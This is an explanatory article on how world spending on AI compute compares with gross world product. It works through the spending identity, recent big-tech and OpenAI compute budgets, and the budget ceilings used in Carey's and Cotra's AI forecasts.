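# AI compute spending as a share of world output, and how AI-driven growth would change it

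## What does it mean to measure AI compute against world output?

Compute is the arithmetic that computer chips carry out when they train or run an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The compute share is the world's annual spending on AI compute divided by gross world product (GWP), the value of all final goods and services that the world produces in the year. Several forecasts of when AI could do most human work depend on how this share will change, because training with more computation has tended to give more capable systems, computation costs money, and nobody can spend more on it than the world produces.

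Ajeya Cotra set the pattern for forecasting AI from compute in her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did, and in which year a developer could afford it. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, lists some reasons for basing a forecast on compute in its visual guide to the report. Many of the algorithms behind recent successes are decades old and became competitive only once researchers had more compute. Compute also has a standard unit, which data and algorithms lack.

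### FLOP, training runs and effective compute

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP measures the size of a computation, and FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware that runs it. A training run is the long computation in which developers repeatedly adjust an AI model's internal numbers until it does well on a large body of data. Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ (2.5 trillion trillion) FLOP to train.

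Better algorithms get the same result from fewer FLOP, so a raw FLOP count understates progress. Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, corrects for this with effective compute, which is physical FLOP multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use them, with 2020 as the base year. If a system takes a tenth as many FLOP to develop in 2025 as it would have in 2020, each FLOP used in 2025 counts as ten. This is a strong simplification because it treats every new idea as a reduction in the compute needed. It therefore assumes that the ideas of 2020 could have produced the same system with enough compute, however enormous the amount. Davidson lists this among his framework's assumptions.

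### The spending identity

The size of the largest training run in a given year breaks down into four factors:

FLOP in the largest run = GWP × compute share × training fraction × FLOP per dollar

The compute share is world spending on AI compute in a year divided by GWP. The training fraction is the part of the world's AI compute that goes into the largest training run. Multiplying the two gives the training share, which is spending on the largest run divided by GWP. FLOP per dollar is the number of operations that a dollar of compute spending buys.

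The equation is true by definition, as long as compute for the largest run costs the same per FLOP as all other AI compute. Using it to make a prediction requires projecting its factors.

Davidson writes the identity more briefly, as software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP in the largest run. "Software" is his multiplier for algorithmic efficiency, so the product is measured in effective compute. He then splits the dollars into world spending on FLOP times the fraction of the world's FLOP used in the largest run. World spending on FLOP is GWP times the compute share, so his formula is the four-factor identity multiplied by software.

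Some round numbers make this concrete. Take a GWP of $100 trillion, the figure in the notes that Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, published with Davidson's summary. Let 0.1% of it go to AI compute, which is $100 billion, and let the largest run take 1% of that, which is $1 billion. (Both percentages are there to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates.)

Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* gives a starting estimate of FLOP per dollar. An A100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, could be rented for about $1 an hour and perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so a dollar buys 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Davidson believes AI companies pay about a third as much per FLOP as cloud customers, so they get roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. A billion dollars then buys 10²⁷ FLOP, 400 times what PaLM took. If algorithms are ten times as efficient as in 2020, a training run of that size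 amounts to 10²⁸ FLOP of effective compute.

Doubling one factor at a time gives the following.

| What doubles | World spending on AI compute | Spending on the largest run | FLOP in the largest run | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 billion | $1 billion | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |
| GWP, to $200 trillion | $200 billion | $2 billion | 2 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Compute share, to 0.2% | $200 billion | $2 billion | 2 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁸ |
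| Training fraction, to 2% | $100 billion | $2 billion | 2 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| FLOP per dollar, to 2 × 10¹⁸ | $100 billion | $1 billion | 2 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Software, to 20 times 2020 | $100 billion | $1 billion | 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁸ |

Every doubling has the same effect on effective compute, but some are much easier to repeat than others. World output growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. A compute share of 0.1% can double at most nine times before the next doubling would exceed world output, and a training fraction of 1% can double at most six times before the next would exceed 100%. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms have no such arithmetical limit, though they may have physical ones. Cotra, for example, modeled the price of computation as halving about every two and a half years, then leveling off after falling by a factor of a million.

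### Why the growth rates add

Forecasters mostly work with growth rates, because the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. To see this, take the natural logarithm of both sides of the identity, which turns the product into a sum, and ask how fast each logarithm changes over time. The rate of change of a quantity's logarithm is its continuous growth rate, written g. So:

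g(FLOP in the largest run) = g(GWP) + g(compute share) + g(training fraction) + g(FLOP per dollar)

For effective compute, add g(software).

The rule is exact only for continuous growth rates, which differ from the yearly percentages in newspapers. A quantity with a continuous growth rate g becomes e^g times as large after a year, where e is about 2.718. The difference is small at low rates, with 3% continuous equal to 3.05% a year, but 40% continuous is 49% a year. At 97% continuous, the quantity becomes about 2.6 times as large in a year, compared with 1.97 times at an ordinary yearly rate of 97%. Over five years, the continuous rate gives a factor of about 128 and the yearly rate a factor of about 30.

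Davidson's longer report gives an example using continuously compounded growth rates. Spending on training grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and software at 40%, so effective compute grows at 110%, which triples it every year. If a fully capable system needs a million times the effective compute of some weaker one, the wait is the natural logarithm of a million (13.8) divided by 1.10, or 12.6 years, which Davidson rounds to 13. Treating the rates as ordinary yearly percentages would multiply effective compute by only 1.3 × 1.4 × 1.4 = 2.55 each year and give a wait of almost 15 years.

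He also guessed that spending on the largest run would initially grow at 97% once investors and governments had grasped AI's economic potential. That rate is the sum of 22% growth in world spending on FLOP and 75% growth in the training fraction. If GWP grows at 3%, the compute share has to grow at 19% to reach the 22%.

The 75% needs some care because Davidson is not consistent about it. Elsewhere in the longer report, he has the training fraction growing at about 110%. In the summary, he describes it as growing about threefold a year but puts the rate at 72%. Threefold growth a year is a continuous rate of 110%, while a continuous rate of 72% is only a little more than a doubling each year. Over two years, the fraction would grow ninefold at the higher rate and roughly fourfold at the lower one, so anyone who reuses the number should check which version they have.

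### What counts as spending on compute

The identity leaves open what to put on the bill, and reasonable answers can be a factor of ten apart.

Suppose a company buys a cluster of chips for $3 billion, expects it to last four years, and uses all of it for one four-month training run. Its capital expenditure, the money it spends in the year on long-lived assets, is $3 billion. Depreciation spreads that price over the cluster's working life at $750 million a year, so the run's share is $250 million. A developer who rented the chips for the same run would pay more, because the rent also has to cover electricity, idle time and the owner's profit. Using Davidson's factor of three, the rent would be about $750 million. Each of these figures is a defensible price for the run, and the choice between them can matter a lot. Davidson's median guess for the most expensive run of 2030 was about $4 billion,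 but he added that an AI company might really pay closer to $1 billion.

The same choice affects the compute share of the whole world. While purchases of chips are steady, yearly capital expenditure and yearly depreciation come out equal. When purchases grow quickly they separate. If the world buys $1 billion of chips in one year, then $2 billion, $4 billion and $8 billion, and each chip lasts four years, capital expenditure in the last year is $8 billion and depreciation is $3.75 billion. Capital expenditure is the right measure of how much of this year's output the world is diverting into chips. For the identity it overstates matters, because most of the FLOP that those $8 billion pay for will happen in later years. (Adding the rent that AI developers pay to cloud companies on top of those companies' purchases would be worse still, since it counts the same chips twice.)

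Yearly chip production also differs from the stock of chips already installed. Davidson points out that if production grows at a constant rate, the stock grows at the same rate, so rough estimates can use one in place of the other. But when production growth speeds up, the stock lags behind. His full model tracks the two separately, which makes AI progress in it slightly slower.

A rising compute share is weak evidence of more compute unless one also knows what happened to prices. In his simpler calculations, Davidson treats "dollars on FLOP" as roughly the number of chips in the world and "FLOP per dollar" as FLOP per chip, and he ignores the possibility that demand raises the price of a chip of given quality. If that price doubled while the number of chips stayed the same, the compute share would double, FLOP per dollar would halve, and the largest training run would stay the same size.

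The training fraction depends on which chips count as AI compute. Davidson commissioned an estimate from Drew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Lohn estimated that the world's discrete graphics processors, which include AI chips, could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year of continuous use. Counting the weaker processors in phones and similar devices raises that to about 2 × 10²⁹. Davidson estimated that the largest training run publicly known as of July 2022 took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is one ten-thousandth of a year's capacity on the narrower count and one hundred-thousandth on the broader one. Davidson thinks the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

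The training fraction also depends on how long a run lasts. A run that uses 30% of the world's AI compute for four months has a training fraction of 10%, because four months is a third of a year. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* considers runs of two to nine months. A developer that holds a tenth of the world's AI chips and uses all of them for a single run of that length would have a training fraction between 1.7% and 7.5%.

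For the rest of the year, those chips run experiments, which are trial runs that help researchers plan the largest one, and inference, which is running a finished model for its users. The compute share includes all of this, but the training fraction includes only the largest run. If demand for inference suddenly doubled and developers bought chips to meet it, the compute share would rise, the training fraction would fall, and the training share would not change. Cotra needed only the training side because she was asking when someone could afford to train a transformative model. A forecast of AI's effect on the economy needs both training and inference, because a model that can do a job can't replace workers until there is enough compute to run copies of it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, therefore covers both, together with output and investment.

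The choice of denominator affects the result less. World output can be converted into dollars at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for many goods and services being cheaper in poorer countries. Using purchasing power parity makes world output larger and the compute share smaller, though by less than a factor of two. Market rates seem more natural for compute because chips trade internationally and buyers have to pay the world price.

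Using one country's output in place of the world's makes a bigger difference. Cotra capped spending on a training run at 1% of the largest country's GDP. Davidson restates her cap as 0.25% of world output, since the United States produces about a quarter of the world's total. Comparing her 1% directly with another forecast's percentage of world output would introduce a fourfold error.

### Why forecasters use a share

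Extrapolating the dollars directly avoids errors in the percentage and works well enough over a few years, but it gives absurd results over longer periods. If spending on the $1 billion run in the example grows at 97% and the $100 trillion world economy grows at 3%, then after about twelve years that one run costs as much as everything the world produces. Davidson avoids this by letting the 97% growth last only until the training fraction reaches its limit, after which spending on the run grows at 22%. Even 22% growth, if it never stopped, would bring spending on the run up to the whole of world output in about sixty years. Forecasting the share instead makes the problem visible from the start, because a share cannot pass 100% and the forecaster has to name some lower figure at which it stops.

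Measuring spending as a share of output also makes different periods comparable. Inflation raises both the cost of compute and the value of output, so much of it cancels. A sum in 1940s dollars is hard to compare with a data-centre budget, but the share of national output that a government spent on a past megaproject can be a rough guide to how much spending a society will tolerate. Cotra used megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project this way when she chose her limit. The comparison is loose because an AI developer can hope to earn back its spending from customers, which a wartime weapons programme could not.

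The other advantage is that GWP is a separate term in the identity, whereas a forecast in dollars includes output growth only implicitly. A forecaster can therefore let AI change GWP. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical account of Davidson's model, describes a loop in which compute and automation help produce each year's output, and part of that output pays for the next year's compute. If automation raised the growth of world output from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest run would grow four percentage points faster even if its share of output followed the same path.

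## How much of world output goes to AI compute now?

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend about $745 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, mostly data centres and the chips inside them. That is 0.58% of gross world product (GWP). About half a percent is a reasonable first estimate of the share of GWP spent on AI compute, although some of that money buys other things and other companies buy AI compute too. A single laboratory's share is far smaller, and a single training run's is smaller still.

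| Year | Spending | Amount | GWP | Share of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 | $0.4 billion | $111.6 trillion | 0.0004% |
| 2024 | All of OpenAI's compute | $7 billion | $111.6 trillion | 0.006% |
| 2025 | All of OpenAI's compute | about $16 billion | $118.2 trillion | 0.014% |
| 2026 | All of OpenAI's compute (committed) | about $50 billion | $128 trillion | 0.04% |
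| 2025 | Capital expenditure of the four companies | $410 billion | $118.2 trillion | 0.35% |
| 2026 | Capital expenditure of the four companies (planned) | $745 billion | $128 trillion | 0.58% |

The rows can't be added up without counting some spending twice, because OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, rented nearly all its compute in 2024, and its rent helps pay for other companies' chips.

World output is easier to measure than AI compute spending. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April, gives GWP for 2024 and 2025, and the World Bank series in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026) differs from it by less than 0.2%. The 2026 total is still a projection, which the IMF put at $126.3 trillion in April. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses data from the October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), puts it above $128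 trillion. The revision lowers the four companies' share from 0.59% to 0.58%, a trivial change compared with the uncertainty about what they are buying.

The choice of denominator changes the share more. The same $745 billion is 0.33% of world output at purchasing power parity, but 2.3% of the American economy, which Voronoi puts at $32.6 trillion for 2026. Newspapers often use the American figure because all four companies are American.

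### What the four largest companies buy

The $410 billion figure for 2025 comes from a Wall Street Journal count in Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026). Planned spending for 2026 has risen since the start of the year. After first-quarter results, the Journal expected more than $670 billion. Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026) put the total as high as $725 billion, apparently by adding up the top of each company's range.

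In July, Alphabet raised its spending target from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. Its finance chief said capacity had arrived faster than expected, according to a Reuters report in Investor.bg's *Целта на Alphabet за разходи за 205 млрд. долара подхрани опасенията* (2026). Some of the increase may therefore be spending that Alphabet would otherwise have done later.

The third-quarter results brought the total to roughly $745 billion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) lists about $220 billion for Amazon, $200 billion for Alphabet, $175 billion for Microsoft and $150 billion for Meta. Microsoft's financial year begins in July, so its figure may not line up with the calendar year. It is at least close to what the company is now spending. Microsoft's capital expenditure was $45.2 billion in the three months to 30 September, about 30% more than a year earlier,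 as ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* reported. Four such quarters would make $181 billion. (Analysts had expected $50.7 billion for the quarter, so not every surprise has been upward.)

The headline totals don't separate AI compute from other spending. Amazon's includes warehouses, and all of them include servers for ordinary cloud computing, search, shopping or social media. Even AI-related spending may go on something other than chips. Mint attributes a $5 billion increase in Alphabet's plan earlier in the year to the purchase of Intersect, which supplies energy to data centres.

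The four companies' AI spending in 2026 is at most their full $745 billion, or 0.58% of GWP. For a rough lower limit, suppose that none of the $410 billion they spent in 2025 was for AI, that they spend the same $410 billion on other things in 2026, and that all the growth is for AI. AI spending is then $335 billion, or 0.26% of GWP. The first assumption clearly understates AI spending, since AI was already the main reason these companies were building in 2025. The last overstates it a little but is plausible. Amazon's spending on property and equipment rose by $59.3 billion, and Mint describes the rise as mostly related to AI. The four companies' AI share is therefore probably in the upper half of the range from 0.26% to 0.58% of GWP.

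Oracle, SpaceX and the Chinese technology companies are outside the four, and their spending adds to the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* says SpaceX expanded its data centres so fast that it now rents some capacity to Google and to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Spending by these other buyers offsets at least part of the non-AI spending included in the $745 billion, so half a percent seems a reasonable figure for the world as a whole.

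These figures measure purchases, which exceed depreciation while they are growing. If the assets last four years and purchases have grown throughout at the latest rate, 82% a year, then for every dollar spent this year, the companies spent 55 cents last year, 30 cents the year before and 17 cents the year before that. This year's depreciation is a quarter of that total, or about 50 cents. Depreciation is therefore about half of capital expenditure, so purchases of 0.58% of GWP mean that roughly 0.3% of GWP in compute is used up. Slower growth in the earlier years would raise that estimate, and buildings that last for decades would lower it.

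A rise in the share from 0.35% to 0.58% buys less additional computation than it would have at 2025 prices, because component prices have risen. Meta raised its 2026 budget partly for this reason, according to Business Standard. Mint reports that a shortage of memory chips pushed up their prices sharply, and that fibre-optic cable, power and land are also scarce.

### One laboratory's bill

OpenAI's compute spending is more relevant to forecasting training runs, because it covers the compute available to one developer. Epoch AI reconstructed the 2024 figure from reports in The Information and The New York Times. According to those reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute, which the accounts spread over several years. The total was $5.8 billion.

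Epoch's own total is about $7 billion, with $5 billion for research and development and $2 billion for inference, according to AIgazine. The $1 billion was probably one year's depreciation on the research compute, whereas Epoch counted the full purchase price, which would explain most of the gap. If so, even a single laboratory's bill changes by about a sixth depending on whether one counts purchases or depreciation.

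OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 can be estimated at about $16 billion, the rounded midpoint of two calculations. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* gives projected research and development compute of about $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* puts inference at 40% of OpenAI's compute, which leaves 60% for research and development and implies a total of $15 billion. For 2026, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's committed compute spending at about $50 billion, around three times the previous year's budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. Both calculations rest on Epoch's estimates, so they are not fully independent.

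OpenAI's compute has thus gone from 0.006% of GWP to 0.04% in two years, if it spends what it has committed. It is also becoming a larger customer relative to the industry. Its bill was equal to about 4% of the four companies' capital expenditure in 2025 and would be nearly 7% in 2026. (These percentages set a bill for using compute against purchases of equipment that will last for years, so they understate OpenAI's part of the compute in use.)

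### How little of the bill goes into the final run

Most of the billions that press reports describe as spending on "training compute" does not go to training the models that customers use. Epoch AI separately estimated the cost of the final training run for each model that OpenAI released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. The estimate leaves out the experiments that came before each final run. AIgazine's account of the results breaks down the spending as follows.

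| Use of OpenAI's compute, 2024 | Amount | Part of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Research, experimental runs and unreleased models | $4.5 billion | 64% |
| Final run of GPT-4.5 | $400 million | 6% |
| Final runs of other released models | $80 million | 1% |
| Inference | $2 billion | 29% |

So the most expensive final run took about one dollar in seventeen. The 64% in the first row is an upper limit on spending for experiments alone, because it includes whatever OpenAI spent on training models that it had not released by March 2025, and some of those could have been large final runs for later products. The bill also covers calendar 2024, while the list of models runs three months past it. The inference row omits the compute that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers.

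Epoch AI found that final training runs were also a small part of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that spend about a tenth as much as OpenAI. The proportions differ between the companies. Epoch suggests that a frontier developer has more possible research directions and has to pay for many experiments to find which ones work, while a follower can skip some of those experiments.

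The final run probably accounts for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more of the time, while engineers tune a final run to keep the hardware busy. As Epoch AI points out, two activities with the same cost can involve different amounts of computation, whereas the spending identity assumes a single price per FLOP. If each dollar spent on the final run bought twice as many FLOP as a dollar spent elsewhere, GPT-4.5's 6% of OpenAI's spending would have been about 11% of its computation.

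The training fraction for the whole world seems to be very small. GPT-4.5's $400 million is 0.1% of what the four companies spent on capital goods in 2025. The true fraction was somewhat higher, because the cost should be compared with spending on AI compute alone, and in 2024, when the total was smaller. It was still probably well below the 1% used to illustrate the identity earlier. If GPT-4.5 was near the largest run of its time, a developer could have made a run many times larger by taking compute away from other uses, without the world buying any more chips.

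The following year, OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5, its flagship of August 2025, than it had for GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI attributes this to post-training, in which developers refine a model after it has learned from a large body of text. OpenAI had found that post-training brought large gains, but scaling it up further would have taken more time and compute, and competition made OpenAI reluctant to wait. If the price of a FLOP did not rise, GPT-5's final run cost less than $400 million, or at most 2.5% of OpenAI's bill for 2025. Meanwhile, inference grew from 29% of the bill to around 40%.

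Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, once it had worked out how to scale post-training productively. That is hard to check, because no training compute estimate turned up for any closed frontier model of 2026 (one whose developer keeps its internal numbers private). If OpenAI's largest run this year takes between 2.5% and 6% of its $50 billion, it will cost about $1.3 billion to $3 billion, or 0.001% to 0.002% of GWP. This estimate assumes the old proportions still hold, but the final run's share of spending could have fallen again.

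### What has driven the growth

Recent growth in AI spending has come mostly from its rising share of GWP, with little contribution from growth in GWP itself. The table divides three increases in spending into the part due to GWP growth and the part due to the change in share. The last column uses continuous growth rates.

| Increase | Spending multiplied by | GWP multiplied by | Share of GWP multiplied by | Part of the growth due to GWP |
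|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs, PaLM (2022) to GPT-4.5 (2024) | 58 | 1.09 | 53 | 2% |
| OpenAI's compute, 2024 to 2026 | 7.1 | 1.15 | 6.2 | 7% |
| Four companies' capital expenditure, 2025 to 2026 | 1.8 | 1.08 | 1.7 | 13% |

The first row is the least certain. Its $7 million figure for PaLM uses the cloud rental price from Davidson's example, but Google trained PaLM on its own chips, and the real cost could easily have been half or double that. The two models were released just under three years apart, so the cost rose about fourfold a year. That rate is based on only two models from different companies, and GPT-5's smaller training run followed almost immediately, so it doesn't establish a steady trend for single runs.

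Even the small part credited to GWP mostly reflects prices and exchange rates. In April, the IMF projected that world output would rise 6.9% in dollars in 2026, but only 2.6% after inflation, with countries weighted at market exchange rates. The 6.9% is the right figure for the identity because compute budgets are also in current dollars, but the 2.6% better measures how much more the world is producing.

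Can one also separate the compute share from the training fraction? Only in part. It helps to split the training fraction in two:

training fraction = the developer's part of the world's AI compute × the largest run's part of the developer's compute

For OpenAI, the second factor fell from about 6% in 2024 to at most 2.5% in 2025, because the company's total spending more than doubled while its largest final run did not cost more. The training share for OpenAI's runs fell from 0.00036% of GWP to no more than 0.00034%. All of the additional spending went to experiments, inference and models not yet released. From 2025 to 2026, the first factor appears to be rising, since OpenAI's spending is growing faster than the four companies' purchases, but the second factor is unknown.

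For the longer period back to PaLM, the closest figure to an earlier training fraction is Davidson's narrower estimate of 0.01% for July 2022. The figure for GPT-4.5 is about 0.1%, which suggests that the training fraction rose roughly tenfold and would leave a rise of about fivefold in the compute share. This split is too unreliable to use in a forecast, because the 2022 estimate includes graphics cards for computer games and the later one compares dollars with capital budgets.

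### Plans beyond 2026

Bank of America expects the capital expenditure of the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, to reach as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24. That would be 0.88% of the $131.9 trillion gross world product the IMF projected in April for that year. That much spending would exceed the companies' cash flow by about $163 billion, and it is unclear whether they can finance it.

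Morgan Stanley, cited by Mint, estimates that technology companies will spend $2.9 trillion on chips, servers and other data-centre infrastructure from 2025 to 2028, an average of about 0.56% of GWP. Given later budgets, this looks low. The four companies' $410 billion for 2025 and $745 billion for 2026, plus Bank of America's $1,163 billion for 2027, already come to $2.3 trillion, leaving less than $600 billion for 2028. Unless spending halves that year or a large part of the capital expenditure is unrelated to data centres, the total will be well above $2.9 trillion.

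None of these figures covers 2030. Interpolating between the IMF's projections for 2027 and 2031 gives a GWP of about $151 trillion that year, so $100 billion of spending would be about 0.07% of GWP, and 1% would be about $1.5 trillion. The table converts several spending paths into shares this way. The paths are illustrative calculations, not company plans.

| Path to 2030 | Spending in 2030 | Share of GWP |
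|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute stays at its 2026 level | $50 billion | 0.03% |
| The four companies stay at their 2026 plans | $745 billion | 0.49% |
| Hyperscalers stay at Bank of America's 2027 figure | $1.16 trillion | 0.77% |
| Hyperscalers keep growing at 56% a year after 2027 | $4.4 trillion | 2.9% |
| OpenAI's compute keeps tripling every year | $4.05 trillion | 2.7% |

The 56% is the growth from the four companies' 2026 plans to Bank of America's 2027 figure, if both cover the same companies. OpenAI's present growth must be short-lived, because if it continued, OpenAI alone would be spending more than five times as much by 2030 as the four largest buyers together plan to spend in 2026 (last row).

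These shares also depend on the IMF's forecast for the world economy, which does not include an AI boom. In April, the IMF projected real growth of 2.4% in 2031 at market exchange rates, slightly below the rate for 2026. If AI made world output in 2030 10% larger than the IMF expects, the $4.4 trillion in the table would be 2.7% of GWP instead of 2.9%.

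## How did the first forecasts set a ceiling on training budgets?

Forecasters began putting ceilings on training budgets after OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a pace no budget could sustain for long. Compute grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a program that classified images, and AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go. Doubling every two years, the usual pace of improvement in computer chips, would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period. According to OpenAI's description of its method in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, it tried to count the operations the hardware actually performed, so the growth doesn't come from increases in the hardware's theoretical speed.

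Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows more than elevenfold each year. The price of computation was falling far more slowly, so developers had to pay for most of the growth with bigger budgets.

### When would the trend run out of money?

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long budgets could keep up with the growth in training compute. He used a doubling time of 3.5 months for compute, which means tenfold growth in a little under a year, and assumed that the price of computation falls tenfold every 4 to 12 years. At those rates, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments.

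Carey set the limit by supposing that the richest actor, the US government, might spend 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, on one experiment. That is 20,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero, and the trend would reach it in five or six years. Private companies would have to stop sooner, because the trend would reach the research budgets of Amazon and Google, around $20 billion each, in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. If new hardware made computation a thousand times cheaper than expected, the trend could last another three or four years, so Carey's outer limit was about a decade. For the trend to continue after that, economic output would have to grow at least tenfold every year.

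(There is a slip in Carey's footnotes. Compute that grows tenfold every 0.97 years grows by 1.03 powers of ten a year, but he used 0.97 for that rate too. With the right number, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years and the government reaches its limit after 4.5 to 5.5 years, about half a year sooner than he calculated.)

Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told a congressional hearing that he expected the trend to continue for five more years on existing hardware. By Carey's figures, private developers would have run out of money before then. The trend slowed long before it reached anyone's limit. GPT-4.5's final run in 2024 cost about $400 million, one five-hundredth of the $200 billion that the trend would have reached by then. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* cites a later analysis with more data that put the doubling time at about six months. Carey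 had said that his dates were upper bounds. This is a general weakness of ceilings as forecasts, since a trend may stop years before it reaches one.

### Cotra's spending path

To find the year when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, Cotra had to estimate spending for every year from 2025 to 2100.

She started by forecasting that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion. To reach that figure, spending would have to double about every six months, which she thought was consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of companies such as Google. She also thought there was enough excitement about AI for several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run that produced little more than promising research results. Her forecast includes secret training runs, which she expected to be the largest.

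For the years to 2040, she estimated how much a company could raise if it had a chance of training a transformative model. In late 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash. Such companies had market values close to $1 trillion, roughly ten times their cash, and she thought one might borrow 10% to 50% of that value for such a project. She also expected these companies to grow faster than the economy. An AI company could therefore spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the project by about 2040. The whole project, including salaries, data and experiments, might cost 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for the final training run, so she settled on $100 billion for that run.

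Projected spending eventually reaches her cap of 1% of the largest country's GDP, or about 0.25% of GWP. It then grows only as fast as that country's economy, at an assumed 3% a year, which is close to the American average of recent decades. She considered tying the cap to world output, since large companies operate globally. She chose national GDP because it offered more historical examples, and because she thought the world would coordinate less well than a single nation, so she would have wanted a smaller percentage for a global cap.

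Accounts of the model differ on how fast spending doubles between 2025 and the ceiling. The forum post *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* gives two years. Hadshar uses 2.5 years and adds that Cotra, who reviewed the comparison, agreed to use this figure from 2025 onwards. Cotra's own argument implies 2.26 years, since growing from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years takes 6.6 doublings, and she rounded this to "about two years".

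To find when the path meets the ceiling, let T be the doubling time and t the number of years after 2025. The largest run costs $1 billion × 2^(t/T). The ceiling is $200 billion × 1.03^t, if 1% of American GDP is about $200 billion at the start. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives:

t = ln 200 / (ln 2 / T − ln 1.03)

| Doubling time | Yearly growth in spending | Path meets the ceiling | Cost of the largest run at that point |
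|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 41% | about 2042 | $330 billion |
| 2.26 years | 36% | about 2044 | $350 billion |
| 2.5 years | 32% | about 2046 | $380 billion |

These amounts are in 2020 dollars. If the $200 billion ceiling starts growing in 2020 instead of 2025, each date moves back by about half a year.

Growth in compute slows abruptly when spending reaches the ceiling. While spending doubles every two years, it adds 35 percentage points to the annual growth of physical compute in the largest run, and cheaper hardware adds 28 (all rates are continuous). At the ceiling, spending adds only 3 points, and growth in physical compute falls from 62% a year to 31%.

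Cotra's reasoning about company finances also supports spending only well below the ceiling of 1% of American GDP. She thought a company would put $100 billion into a final training run, but in her model the ceiling would be about $310 billion by 2040. Her case for spending more than $100 billion depends on the comparison with government megaprojects.

In August 2022 Cotra revised the model. A fall in technology shares made her slightly less confident of a $1 billion training run by 2025, but she moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, partly because computation was cheaper than she had estimated. She had based her prices on renting an older chip. Its successor provided two to three times as much computation per dollar, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and developers had learned to use more of their chips' capacity. These corrections raised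 her estimate of FLOP per dollar almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸. A billion-dollar run would therefore be about ten times as large as she had thought, which matters far more than a small doubt about whether anyone would pay for it by 2025.

### Is 1% a reasonable ceiling?

Cotra chose 1% by looking at two American projects. She put the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years, and that of the Apollo moon programme at 3.6% over its four peak years. Both figures are several years of spending divided by one year's GDP. Annual spending was much lower. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a study for the US Congress, found that it peaked at 0.4% of GDP for each project.

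The table puts these projects beside some investment booms, as shares of national GDP.

| Episode | Share in the peak year | Whole cost, as a share of one year's GDP | Who paid | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | 0.4% | about 1% | Government | One project |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | 0.4% | about 2.4% | Government | One project |
| British railways, 1830s | – | about 13% | Private investors | An industry |
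| British railways, 1840s | – | about 30% | Private investors | An industry |
| US railways, 1870 | 6.0% | – | Mostly private investors | An industry |
| US telecoms, 2000 | 1.2% | – | Private investors | An industry |

Cotra's total for Apollo is hard to reconcile with the budgets. Four years at the peak rate of 0.4% of GDP would come to 1.6%. Counting all of NASA's spending doesn't close the gap, since Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts it at about 0.8% in the peak year, or at most 3.2% over four years. Carey's figures for NASA's peak, $4.5 billion out of a GDP of $815 billion, give only 0.55%. Stine reports that Apollo cost $19.4 billion over fourteen years, which is 2.4% of the same $815 billion GDP.

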